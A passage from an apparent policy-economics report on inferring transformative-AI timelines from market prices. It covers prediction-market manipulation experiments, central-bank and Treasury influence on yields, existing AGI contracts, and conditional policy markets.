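That experiment had no outside observers to mislead. Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added people who could not trade but earned money for correctly forecasting whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned more when more observers forecast a particular value. They tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts were as accurate as before.

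These results show less than they seem to, because the prices were not very accurate even without manipulators, so manipulators could not do much damage. Hanson, Oprea and Porter used a market design from a well-known 1988 experiment, in which traders with different clues had apparently pooled them. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) repeated that experiment with an adequate sample and largely failed to get the same result, though traders did pool their clues under a modified design.

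Deck and colleagues made their manipulators far more powerful. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue had a two-thirds chance of being right. A manipulator who knew the asset's value had a third of the money in the market, and earned more when forecasters put more money on the wrong value. The manipulator's own trading losses did not matter.

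Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 in one set of rounds and 0.59 in another. With manipulators, it was 0.02, so the price was useless. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than guessing, since the correlation between their investments and the truth was −0.51. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the rounds when they were active, so the prospect of losing money might not deter manipulators in a real market.

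This was a single session with eight ordinary traders, and a different group might have resisted better. The manipulation also showed in the trading data. Trading volume rose by more than half, and the manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The balance between offers to buy and to sell therefore still contained information, which the most successful forecasters used. An official could do the same until manipulators learned to place misleading offers too.

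### When officials stop trusting the price

Manipulators can also do harm by making officials ignore an accurate price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) separated this effect from the distortion of the price itself. In each of 14 sessions, eight traders bought and sold three securities, one for each possible state of the world. Only the security for the true state paid out. Half the traders could rule out one of the two false states and half could rule out the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true state.

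Four managers then saw the prices and voted on a policy. They earned 400 points for adopting the policy that suited the true state, lost 400 for adopting a wrong one, and earned 100 for keeping the status quo. In about half the rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In some sessions everyone knew whether manipulators were active. In the others, the managers and remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that they were.

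| Condition | Highest price belonged to the true state | Managers adopted the right policy |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but people were unsure | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people were unsure | 68% | 43% |

Suspicion alone made the decisions worse, even though the prices were no worse at identifying the true state. The managers in the second row earned an average of 237 points from their votes, but would have earned 374 if they had always followed the highest price.

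When manipulators were active, the managers would still have done better by following the highest price than by keeping the status quo. Instead, their votes were worth less than the 100 points available by ignoring the market. Caution cannot explain this, because a cautious manager would have kept the status quo, and between a fifth and a third of the votes went to a policy that the prices were evidence against.

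The managers could have used the gap between the two highest prices to judge when to trust them. In the rounds with manipulators, the highest price belonged to the true state in 25 of the 28 cases where it was at least four times the second highest. An official inferring AI timelines from prices would have no such simple guide. Many investors have an obvious interest in AI policy, so the official would always have reason to suspect manipulation and would rarely find out afterwards whether it had occurred.

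### How far the results carry over to AI

The traders in the contingent capital experiment had a much easier task than investors in AI. They knew the true value to within 60 cents and that conversion would change it by exactly $2. Most mistakes happened when the true value was so close to $5 that some traders could not tell whether it was above or below. If a government set a threshold for the pace of AI progress, no trader could be sure whether the true pace was above or below it, so mistakes would probably occur over a much wider range of values.

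Real traders have less reason than the students to correct a distorted price, because an investor betting on transformative AI may wait decades for a payoff. A student who bought an underpriced share received its true value within two minutes. Officials would also have less chance to learn than the student regulators, who found out the true value after every round, because a government may have to decide on drastic AI rules only once. Practice might not help much, though, since Choo and colleagues found that experience had no systematic effect on prices or votes.

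The laboratory was harsher than real markets in other respects. The $2 effect of conversion was a third of the range of possible values, so these experiments are weak evidence about policies that would hardly move a price. Money was also more concentrated in the laboratory than in the Treasury market, where nobody owns a third of it. However, someone might own that share of the money in a small market set up to forecast AI.

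Using students is probably a smaller problem. Davis and colleagues point out that in experiments on price bubbles, company managers and professional stock traders made much the same mistakes as students. But professionals who spent months studying a government's rule might predict its decisions better than students who had just heard the instructions, which would reduce the confusion near the threshold.

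The error rates therefore cannot be applied to AI policy. A government could get more relevant ones by testing its proposed rule before announcing it, in a laboratory experiment where the policy's effect is uncertain and traders have only vague clues. The experiment would not cost much, since Davis and colleagues paid their participants about $10,000 in total, an average of $23.25 each.

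## How central banks and treasuries use and move market prices

Central banks have used market prices for decades to make decisions that move those prices, and the traders they face are professionals with far more than $23 at stake. Their record is the closest precedent for a government that wants to infer AI timelines from bond yields. Central banks usually use prices to estimate investors' forecast of inflation.

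### Getting an inflation forecast out of a swap

Besides comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, central banks look at inflation swaps. In these contracts one party pays a fixed annual rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. If both parties expected inflation of 2.5% and neither cared about risk, they would agree on a fixed rate of 2.5%. Neither party has to buy a bond, so the swap rate depends less on how easily investors can sell a particular bond.

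Current inflation often reflects an oil shock or a tax change that will soon pass. Central bankers therefore calculate the rate for a later period, usually the five years that begin five years from now. Suppose the five-year swap rate is 2.7% and the ten-year rate is 2.6%. The rate for years six to ten is

(1.026¹⁰ / 1.027⁵)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 2.5%

That figure still contains a risk premium, and economists need a model of how inflation behaves to remove it. Suppose inflation is 4% now and has averaged 2%. If economists estimate that half of any gap from the average closes each year, the model's inflation forecast for years six to ten is 2.0%, and the remaining 0.5 points of the figure are attributed to the premium. If only a tenth of the gap closes each year, the forecast is about 2.9% and the premium is −0.4 points, which would mean that investors worry more about low inflation than about high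 inflation. Decades of data often fit both speeds about equally well, so some models also use surveys of professional forecasters to help estimate the speed.

The models that Christensen and Rudebusch used for the natural rate, r\*, work on the same principle. Two of the four use only TIPS prices, because a mistake in modelling inflation could distort the rest of the model. Two of the four correct for the difficulty of trading TIPS. On any given day, the four estimates span about a percentage point. A one-point error in the ten-year real rate is as large as the effect of a 10% chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 2036.

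Expectations of AI could also distort these models' estimates, which are based on past data in which transformative AI never arrived. If investors came to expect it to arrive in the 2030s, interest rates for those years could climb well above their past average. A model that forecast a return to that average would attribute much of the climb to a larger premium, and subtracting the premium would then remove that part of the signal.

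Changes in the interest rate that Treasury prices imply for the tenth year from now explain more than 80% of the variation in annual changes in the ten-year yield over the past 50 years, according to Covitz and Engstrom (2026) in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*. That rate's rise over the last five years was the largest since the late 1970s and early 1980s.

### The European Central Bank in 2014

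In August 2014 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, told the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole that the five-year swap rate five years ahead had fallen 15 basis points that month, to just below 2%. He called it the bank's usual measure of medium-term inflation. The bank was aiming for inflation below, but close to, 2%. It cut interest rates in September and announced purchases of private-sector debt. In January 2015, with the swap rate down to around 1.5%, it announced that it would buy €60 billion of bonds a month, mostly government bonds.

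If investors had been certain that the bank would bring inflation back to its target within five years, the swap rate would have stayed near 2% whatever happened to the economy in the meantime. Its fall therefore suggested that they were losing confidence in the bank. Part of the fall may have come from a change in the premium, since professional forecasters cut their long-term forecasts by much less. The swap rate depended on what investors thought the bank would do, but this was not a problem for the bank, which wanted to know whether they were losing confidence in it. It would be a problem for a government deciding whether to restrict AI, which needs a forecast of what happens without the restrictions.

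Draghi named an indicator but never a level at which the bank would act. Investors spent that autumn guessing when it would start buying government bonds. By Bernanke and Woodford's reasoning, this should have held the swap rate up, but the rate fell. Expected action may have weakened the warning but didn't eliminate it, as the theory predicts when an authority responds gradually and investors doubt that it will succeed.

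### Forecasts built on the market's interest rates

The Bank of England has used market prices more mechanically, as an input to its inflation forecasts. *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford 2007) reports that the Bank often described its aim as setting policy so that its forecast of inflation eight quarters ahead equals 2%. Forecasting inflation requires an assumption about interest rates, and the Bank's main forecast assumes that rates will follow the path investors expect. If that forecast is below 2%, investors can infer that the Bank thinks the path they expect is too high.

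In November 2022 investors expected the Bank of England's interest rate to peak at about 5.25%. The Bank forecast that inflation would fall to zero within three years if the rate followed that path, and to 0.8% if the rate stayed at 3%. Most of its policymakers said that if rates had to rise further, they would peak below the level investors expected. Inflation lasted longer than the Bank had forecast, and in August 2023 the rate reached its peak of 5.25%, the level investors had expected before the Bank tried to correct them.

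The investors' path is a forecast of the Bank's decisions, and the Bank then uses it to help make those decisions. Bernanke criticised this practice in *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review the Bank commissioned after failing to foresee the surge in inflation. If the policymakers disagree with the market path, their main forecast describes an economy they don't expect, and they can only hint at what they do expect. He recommended giving that forecast less prominence and publishing alternative scenarios alongside it. He also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show the range of possible outcomes as shaded bands. He left open whether the Bank should publish its own expected path for interest rates, as Norway's central bank does.

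An AI timeline inferred from market prices has the same flaw and would be harder to correct. The Bank of England can look up the policy that investors expect, because bond and swap prices give a figure for every future year, but no market provides a similar figure for how strict AI regulation will be in 2031.

### Reading one's own reflection

In 1994 the economist Paul Samuelson compared a central bank that consults the markets to a monkey with a mirror. The monkey thinks it is learning something from another monkey's reactions, but the reactions are its own.

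Morris and Shin explain how sensible traders could produce this result. A trader who plans to sell next month cares what other people will pay then, and everyone has heard the central bank's announcement, so she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies and gives her own research less. Suppose a government agency announces that AI will add 1 percentage point to annual growth, while traders' own research suggests 3 points. If the announcement gets 80% of the weight, prices will imply 1.4 points, which the agency might take as confirmation that it was roughly right. If the agency knew the weight, it could work back to the traders' figure of 3, but an error of 0.2 points in measuring the market's forecast would put its estimate of that figure off by a full point.

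*The Fed and the Secular Decline in Interest Rates* (Hillenbrand, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that investors follow the central bank. Hillenbrand added up the changes in Treasury yields on the days around Federal Reserve meetings and found that they accounted for the whole of the long decline in yields, while movements on other days cancelled out over time. The usual explanations for the decline, such as ageing populations, do not explain why it happened around Fed meetings. Long-term yields fell when the Fed cut its short-term rate and when its officials lowered their forecast of where that rate would settle. Hillenbrand concludes that investors were taking guidance from the Fed about the distant future.

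Christensen and Rudebusch repeated the exercise with later data, using the same three-day windows as for AI releases. The table multiplies their average daily changes by the number of days, so the totals are approximate.

| Period | Ten-year yield, days around meetings | Ten-year yield, all other days | Estimates of r\*, days around meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 to December 2019 | −3.6 points | −0.5 points | −0.6 to −1.5 points |
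| January 2020 to September 2025 | −1.4 points | +3.6 points | −0.2 to −0.5 points |

Before the pandemic, almost all of the fall in yields happened around meetings, on a tenth of trading days. The statistics are consistent with an effect of anywhere from about half a point to almost seven points. Since 2020, yields have kept falling around meetings but have risen by far more on other days, so investors seem to have formed their views of long-term rates from something other than the meetings.

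If Hillenbrand is right about the earlier period, the Fed could have mistaken falling long-term yields in 2012 for independent evidence that r\* was low, when investors had partly got that idea from the Fed. The change after 2020 makes this error harder to correct, because subtracting the Fed's influence as measured up to 2019 from later yields would have made estimates of r\* worse.

Governments now publish their own assessments of AI, and some have evaluators who see new models before the public does, so investors would have good reason to follow these assessments. The more closely investors followed them, the less a government would learn by comparing them with market prices.

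### Share prices and the expectation of help

Central banks also respond to share prices. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) found that since the mid-1990s, falls in share prices between Fed meetings have predicted interest rate cuts. Traders use "Fed put" for their belief that the Fed will protect them against falling prices, as a put contract protects its owner. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also searched the Fed's minutes and transcripts and found that policymakers often discussed the stock market, and that negative remarks about it tended to come before rate cuts. The officials mainly worried that people who had lost money on shares would spend less.

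This response pushes share prices back up, so it can hide a warning. Traders who expect a rate cut will sell less, so a 10% fall in share prices signals worse news than it would if the Fed ignored the market. Share prices have still fallen steeply several times since the 1990s, and the Fed has noticed. It has never promised to act at a particular level of the S&P 500, and a quarter-point cut offsets only part of a recession's damage to profits.

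### Why central banks don't rely on one price

Central banks have tried tying policy to a single number that everyone can observe. Under the gold standard they fixed the price of gold, which kept prices fairly stable over the very long run. But the value of gold could drift for years relative to everything else, and Woodford describes policy as completely subordinated to a target that had little to do with what anyone wanted to stabilise. After the link to gold ended in the early 1970s, many economists recommended targeting the growth of the money supply. Banks and their customers then changed how they used money, the relation between money and spending became unstable, and few central banks now give the money supply much attention.

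Woodford prefers an approach in which the central bank commits to a goal but is free to choose its evidence. Staff combine models, surveys, market prices and their own judgement into a forecast, and policymakers adjust interest rates until the forecast meets the target. A bank with that much freedom could easily fool itself or the public, so Woodford wants it to regularly publish its forecasts and the reasoning behind each decision. Outsiders can then check whether the bank is following a consistent strategy.

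Some officials go further and leave certain prices out. According to benemons in *The Bond Signal*, Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, regards long-term yields as one input but says they offer no guidance on what the Fed should do. She thinks they reflect geopolitics, public finances and now borrowing to fund AI data centres. She puts more trust in short-term rates, where investors clearly understand how the Fed responds to news.

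These safeguards work partly because inflation figures come out every month. A central bank that misreads the swap market will usually find out within a year or two, and can then give that market less weight. A government inferring AI timelines from market prices would have no comparable check until transformative AI arrived or conspicuously failed to. It could still use several indicators and publish its reasoning, as central banks do, but it would lack the experience that taught them how much weight to give each indicator.

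### The dispute over AI at the Federal Reserve

Bond investors who think about AI also have to consider how the Fed will respond to it, and Fed officials disagree about that. Michael Barr expects AI to raise r\*, the neutral interest rate, because companies will want more capital to take advantage of the technology and households will save less if they expect their wages to grow. The Fed would then have to set a higher rate.

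Stephen Miran, a former Fed governor, shares Warsh's view that AI will lower costs and inflation enough to allow lower interest rates. Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary". Christensen and Rudebusch read this as implying a lower r\* in the longer run. The two views are easier to reconcile if AI first cuts costs and later raises the demand for capital, but nobody knows how long the first stage would last.

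Suppose investors learn that AI will add a percentage point to annual growth. If they think Barr's view will prevail, they might expect the Fed's rate to be one percentage point higher for the next three years. If they think Warsh's will, they might expect it to be one point lower. The ten-year yield averages expected short-term rates over ten years, so it would be 30 basis points higher in the first case and 30 lower in the second. This 60-basis-point difference is as large as the effect of a 6% chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 2036, and it would come entirely from beliefs about how the Fed will set rates.

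Governments cannot safely ignore the Fed when reading AI timelines from distant interest rates, even if they look only at rates for years six to ten. Those rates should be less affected by Fed policy, since most economists think a central bank cannot hold real interest rates away from their natural level for that long. But on Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, the TIPS yield for those years fell by a total of about 3.4 percentage points around Fed meetings between 1997 and 2019. Either the Fed had more influence on distant rates than the theory allows, or investors treated its decisions as news about the distant future.

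Officials' statements about AI are also an imperfect guide to what they will do. At Jackson Hole in August 2026, Warsh said that profits and business investment were booming and that recent inflation figures showed no meaningful improvement. He also said that the old belief in a lasting excess of capital no longer held, which sounds closer to Barr's view. *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) reports that the market-implied chance of a September rate rise jumped from 35% to 62%. By early November the Fed had begun raising rates, and the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* listed the increases among the reasons for higher yields, along with stronger economic activity and disrupted energy supplies.

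When the odds of a quarter-point rise go from 35% to 62%, the expected short-term rate rises by about 7 basis points. If investors took the speech as a sign that rates would be that much higher throughout the next decade, the ten-year yield would rise by about the same amount. Yields have moved by only about 10 basis points around a typical AI model release, so a researcher would have struggled to separate the effect of a model released that week from the effect of the speech.

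### The Treasury's purchases of long-term bonds

On 18 August 2026 the thirty-year Treasury yield reached 5.34%, its highest since 2007. The next morning the Treasury announced larger buybacks of bonds with ten to thirty years left to run. The limit on each buyback would rise from $2 billion to at least $4 billion on 9 September. *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks* (U.S. Treasury, 2026) gives the aim as "greater liquidity support". Older bonds trade less often than new ones, and a regular buyer makes them easier to sell.

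Few observers thought this was the whole reason. The Treasury normally changes its buybacks once a quarter and had published its schedule only two weeks earlier. The speed of the sell-off and the level of yields "almost certainly played a role", according to CFR's *What the Treasury’s Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told traders that they were misreading the fundamentals. According to Klein, Bessent later said he had only wanted to let them know that "things maybe aren't a one-way trip".

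*US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations* (Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns, 2026) reports that the thirty-year yield had already slipped a little on the morning of the announcement and fell as low as 5.187% afterwards. That was 15 basis points below the previous day's peak. If real yields fell by as much, anyone inferring AI timelines from them would have concluded that the chance of extinction or limitless abundance within thirty years had dropped by about four percentage points overnight, even though nothing about AI had changed.

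The effect on the level of yields did not last. On 9 September the Treasury capped its first enlarged purchase at $6 billion, and the ten-year yield rose above 4.85% that day, its highest since 2023 (Revell, 2026, *Treasury to buy back up to $6B in longer-term debt*). Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that yields on ten-, twenty- and thirty-year bonds were still rising at the start of October. According to EconoTimes's summary of their analysis, the purchases probably made old bonds easier to trade but could not offset higher expected short-term rates and investors' demand for more compensation on long-term debt.

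The amounts were small. The U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026) lists seven purchases of long-term ordinary bonds between 10 September and 4 November. At the new limit of $6 billion each, they would total $42 billion, compared with $14 billion under the old limit. The extra $28 billion is less than 0.1% of the nearly $40 trillion public debt. The Treasury can also buy less than the limit, as it did on 17 November, when it bought $1.18 billion of bonds against a limit of $6 billion, according to EconoTimes.

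Purchases can still affect the prices of particular bonds. Connolly and Struby (2024), in *Treasury Buybacks, the Federal Reserve's Portfolio, and Changes in Local Supply*, studied an earlier programme from 2000 to 2002. The bonds the Treasury bought rose in price on the days the purchases settled, as did bonds with similar maturities. Comparing the two groups would therefore understate the programme's effect on yields.

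The purchases also affect ordinary bonds and TIPS differently. The schedule limits each purchase of TIPS to between $500 million and $750 million. Suppose the programme lowers ordinary thirty-year yields by 10 basis points and leaves TIPS yields unchanged. The gap between them would shrink, and investors would appear to expect less inflation. A researcher who estimates real rates by subtracting forecasters' inflation expectations from ordinary yields, as Chow and colleagues did for most of their countries, would wrongly conclude that the real rate had fallen and that the chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years had dropped by about 3 percentage points. TIPS yields would be more accurate in this case, although some investors who sold ordinary bonds to the Treasury might buy TIPS with the money.

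AI companies' borrowing pushes yields up, which works against the effect of buybacks. Continuum Economics' *Bessent’s Buybacks* cites forecasts that companies with good credit ratings will issue around $300 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. It calculates that a year of enlarged buybacks would remove about a third as much interest-rate risk from the market as those bonds add.

### When investors expect the Treasury to step in

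The Treasury used to buy bonds on a schedule, without targeting a price. Since August, investors have had reason to expect larger purchases when yields jump. OMFIF's *Bessent’s buyback experiment goes off-script* (2026) calls this a debt-management version of a "Treasury put" and warns that a muted response next time would itself be a bad signal. Yields could then jump because the Treasury had done nothing, and a researcher looking for that day's AI news would find a large market reaction with no scheduled purchase to explain it.

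Investors who expected the Treasury to cap yields would buy bonds before it did, so the cap could hold without the Treasury buying any. If those investors also came to expect transformative AI sooner, much of that change might never show in yields. The Treasury would not need a policy on AI for this to happen, because it saves money by keeping yields low, whatever is pushing them up.

The yields of September and October suggest that investors do not believe in such a cap. The Levy Institute's *Treasury Buybacks* compares the Treasury's programme to a peashooter and the Fed's power over interest rates to a bazooka. The Treasury has to fund buybacks by borrowing or by drawing on its cash balance. The Fed can instead create money, and since 2008 it has done so to buy bonds on a vast scale, with the open aim of lowering long-term yields. Warsh would like to shrink the Fed's holdings, which would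 tend to push yields up.

The Treasury could also change how many long-term bonds it sells. In November it stopped promising to keep its auctions the same size for "at least" the next several quarters. Many analysts took this as preparation for selling fewer twenty- and thirty-year bonds and more with shorter maturities, according to China National Radio's Chinese-language *Paving the Way for Smaller Long-Bond Auctions?* (2026). Wells Fargo and TD Securities expect the change in August 2027. Investors who agree will pay more for thirty-year bonds now because they expect them to be scarcer later. The thirty-year yield would then fall relative to the ten-year yield, as it would if investors moved some of their probability of transformative AI from the 2040s to the early 2030s.

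Researchers can exclude the days of buybacks and Treasury announcements from an event study, since the dates are public. This does not remove the effect of investors' expectations of future purchases, which influence yields every day. Comparing Treasury yields with swap rates provides a partial check on this effect, because the Treasury does not buy swaps.

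## Ways a government could use AI price signals

Central banks treat market prices as one kind of evidence among many, but a government could give prices a larger role. A hypothetical AI ministry might have to decide whether to restrict the training of the most powerful models, how many testers to hire and when to prepare for mass unemployment. It could watch prices as one indicator among several, start a review when prices move unusually, tie a policy to a price with a trigger rule, or pay for a market in contracts written around its own questions. The evidence comes mostly from banks, elections and interest rates, so applying it to AI policy requires inference.

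| Design | What the ministry would learn | How it could fail | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching prices | How investors' views of growth and AI profits are changing, mixed with much else | Officials pick whichever price supports their existing view | Economists who can separate the causes, and decisions that hardly move prices |
| Prompting a review | That something has changed and deserves a closer look | False alarms, or silence when expected rules offset the news | Its own testers, and reviews on fixed dates as well |
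| Trigger rule | Little, when the price is near the threshold | Traders anticipate the policy, or somebody moves the price | A policy that does not push the price back, and a price that is expensive to move |
| Purpose-made contracts | The probability of a stated event, with or without a given policy | Thin trading, loose wording, or payouts that nobody values | A subsidy, an impartial judge and rules for insiders |

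There seems to be no public example of a government or official body adopting or proposing any of these designs for AI timelines. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, has an innovation committee that discussed both AI and prediction markets in August 2026. But *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these were separate topics and that the AI session covered AI's use in derivatives markets. A finance ministry could still be watching bond yields for signs of transformative AI without disclosing it.

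### Watching prices and starting reviews

Watching prices costs almost nothing, and evidence from banking suggests that it helps. Birchler and Facchinetti reviewed studies of bank shares and debt and concluded that market prices reflected some information supervisors lacked, and that supervisors had some information prices did not reflect. However, the data came from years when supervisors probably did not react much to prices, so investors had little reaction to anticipate.

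Watching more prices does not necessarily help. In Bond and Goldstein's model, giving the government more securities to learn from sometimes made prices less informative overall.

Tracking more prices also makes it easier for officials to pick the ones that support what they already want. In the first half of November 2026, an official who wanted restrictions could have pointed to rising real yields, and one who opposed them could have pointed to falling chip shares. The ministry could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which prices it will use and what movement would change its mind.

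Letting prices prompt a review is a slightly stronger commitment. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in 2001 that large changes in what a bank pays to borrow "can prompt more intensive monitoring". In 2009 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed a stress test for any bank whose market price deteriorated past a set level. Officials would then base their response on the test results rather than on the price.

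But a review that always ended in restrictions would in effect be a trigger rule. In the earlier chip example, each unit of AI progress adds 10 points to an index, and the government wants rules above a pace of 5, which would lower the index by 30 points. Suppose the pace has been 4, with the index at 140, and traders learn that it is now 6. If they expect a review to end in rules, the index falls to 130. A ministry that looked only for rises would miss the news, so it should investigate unusual movements in either direction. Even then, it would miss a jump from 4 to 7, because the faster progress would add 30 points and the expected rules would remove 30, leaving the index at 140. Reviews on fixed dates would catch such cases.

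Price signals would cause many false alarms. If a 10% monthly move in the main index of chip shares had triggered a review, the ministry would have held reviews for October and November 2026. It would have found that investors were worried about corporate debt, the midterm elections and the head of Nvidia. The wasted staff time is tolerable if the ministry keeps the reviews quiet. If it announced a review, investors might expect restrictions and sell chip shares, which could trigger another review.

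### Trigger rules

A trigger rule is attractive because officials tend to put off unpopular decisions. Birchler and Facchinetti explain that bank supervisors dislike intervening publicly, and that economists propose price triggers to force them to act anyway. An AI ministry might also need such a rule if a trillion-dollar industry were pressing it not to act.

But traders anticipate the rule, as they do in currency markets. In 1991 Paul Krugman analysed central banks that promise to keep an exchange rate within a band, and found that the promise affects the rate long before it reaches the edge. If everyone fully believes the promise, the central bank never has to intervene. That suits a central bank whose goal is a stable exchange rate, but an AI ministry could not tell from a stable price whether the danger had gone.

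A trigger is safer for policies that hardly affect the price, such as releasing money for retraining. Even then, the law has to specify a price that everyone can observe, and nobody can observe how much of a bond yield is due to AI. A rule to release the money once the ten-year real yield reached 2.5% would have taken effect by October 2026, although AI probably accounted for only a small part of the rise in yields.

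### Existing markets on artificial general intelligence

Two of the largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, already offer contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Each contract pays $1 if the stated event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies roughly a 12% chance.

Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or its official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" by the end of 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). Kalshi's pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by a given date, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*

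| OpenAI announces AGI | Exchange | Date of price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 12% |
| Before 2027 | Kalshi | April 2026 | 15% |
| Before 2028 | Kalshi | April 2026 | 26% |
| Before 2030 | Kalshi | April 2026 | 44% |

Subtracting each Kalshi price from the next gives an 11% chance of an announcement in 2027, 18% in 2028 or 2029, and 56% later or never. This set of probabilities has the form of an AI timeline, which no bond or share price provides directly.

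However, this timeline is for an announcement by OpenAI, not for AGI itself. OpenAI might announce AGI to attract investors or avoid the word to escape regulation, and another company might build AGI first. Neither contract defines AGI. ClearMarket gives Polymarket's wording a C for clarity, partly because it has no rule for conflicting sources. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in late 2025 traders on Manifold, which uses play money, thought AGI itself was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

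Few people trade the Polymarket contract. By June total trading had reached $78,000, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* listed 504 traders and $9,139 of liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against. By contrast, The Information reported nearly $10 million of bets on the release of a single OpenAI model. People evidently prefer questions that resolve within weeks.

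The ministry could write a better contract, such as one that pays out if official statistics show the US economy growing by more than 10% in any year before 2036. OpenAI could not trigger a payout by issuing a statement, but the contract would settle only after the economy had been transformed. A contract on an earlier milestone would settle in time but reveal less about transformative AI.

Contracts that companies need for their own business might attract more trading. Kalshi's chief executive wants to create a futures market in AI computing power (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). AI companies could use it to fix their computing costs in advance, as airlines do with fuel. The futures prices would show the ministry how scarce traders expected computing power to be. This would help it interpret chip companies' share prices but would not give it a date for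 transformative AI.

### What Federal Reserve staff research found

The best official evidence on these exchanges is a Federal Reserve staff working paper from February 2026, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026). It compares Kalshi's prices with surveys and older financial contracts, converting the prices into probabilities by subtraction, as with the AGI contracts.

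Kalshi's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions 150 days ahead were about as accurate as those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys. On the day before a meeting, the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely was right every time, a record interest-rate futures did not match. Kalshi's traders also predicted headline inflation better than the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and did about as well on unemployment and core inflation (which excludes food and energy).

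The prices also responded quickly to news. The probability of a rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after two Fed governors spoke, then fell after an unexpectedly strong jobs report. A survey run every six weeks would have missed both movements.

Diercks and colleagues warn that the prices may include risk premiums, and that contracts on unlikely outcomes trade so rarely that their prices can be out of date. DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* contrasts the researchers' enthusiasm with an analysis from the research network CEPR, which treats Kalshi's prices as useful indicators but not precise forecasts.

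The good record is for events that recur every month or every few weeks, so traders find out quickly whether they were right and can improve. A contract on transformative AI by 2036 would give them one result after ten years. The Fed contracts also attract far more money. Kalshi lets one trader risk up to $7 million in a single market, about 90 times the total traded on Polymarket's AGI contract by June.

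### Long waits and worthless payouts

A ten-year contract ties up money on both sides of the bet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and an investor thinks the chance of that is 20%. She could instead earn 5% a year on government bonds, which would turn a dollar into about $1.63 over the ten years, so she will buy the contract only if it costs less than 12 cents. Betting against it costs a dollar minus the price, and that money earns no interest either, so she will do so only if the price is above 51 cents. At prices in between, she is better off with bonds and has no reason to correct the price.

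The ministry could fix most of this by paying interest on the stakes or investing them in a stock fund. Neither would address the problem described earlier, that the contract pays out when everyone may be dead or too rich to need the money.

Reversing the payments would help in principle. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction could pay a worried person $100 now, and the worried person would pay back more in 2036 if humanity survived. But this is just a loan, and its interest rate would depend on the same beliefs that are supposed to affect bond yields. An exchange would also require the worried person to lock up enough money to guarantee repayment, so she couldn't spend the $100 while she could still enjoy it.

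### Contracts that depend on a policy

Bond and share prices reflect investors' guesses about what governments will do. A conditional contract avoids this by specifying the policy. One contract might pay if transformative AI arrives by 2030, on the condition that the ministry has restricted training, and another might pay for the same event on the condition that it has not. If a contract's condition is not met, the exchange cancels its trades and refunds the money. The second contract would give the ministry the forecast it most needs, which is how likely transformative AI is by 2030 if the ministry does nothing.

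Robin Hanson has long argued that governments should use speculative markets to choose policies, in a system he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would decide how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. Hanson thinks democracies often fail because they do not gather the available information, whereas speculators lose money if they ignore it. He points to markets that did better than established forecasters, such as one inside Hewlett-Packard that usually beat the company's official sales forecasts.

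The main objection is that a government may choose a policy for reasons that also affect the outcome. In an invented example, AI research is equally likely to be going fast or slowly, and a ministry's confidential tests usually reveal which.

| State of AI research | Chance that the ministry restricts training | Chance of arrival by 2030 with restrictions | Chance of arrival by 2030 without restrictions |
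|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Slow | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Restrictions make early arrival less likely in both cases. But traders know that if the ministry imposes restrictions, the tests have probably revealed fast progress, so they will price the contract with restrictions at 36.5% and the one without at 15%. An official who took the difference as the effect of the policy would conclude that restrictions more than double the chance of transformative AI by 2030. If the ministry decided by tossing a coin, the prices would be 22.5% with restrictions and 35% without, and the difference would correctly measure the policy's effect.

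Hanson replies that the bias disappears if, when they decide, the decision-makers know nothing that traders don't. The ministry could achieve this by publishing its test results just before deciding, though in Bond and Goldstein's model publishing them before people trade would discourage trading. It could also decide 5% of cases by lottery and pay out on trades only in those cases. But traders would then get refunds 95% of the time and have little reason to do research, and a government is unlikely to decide on a ban by lottery.

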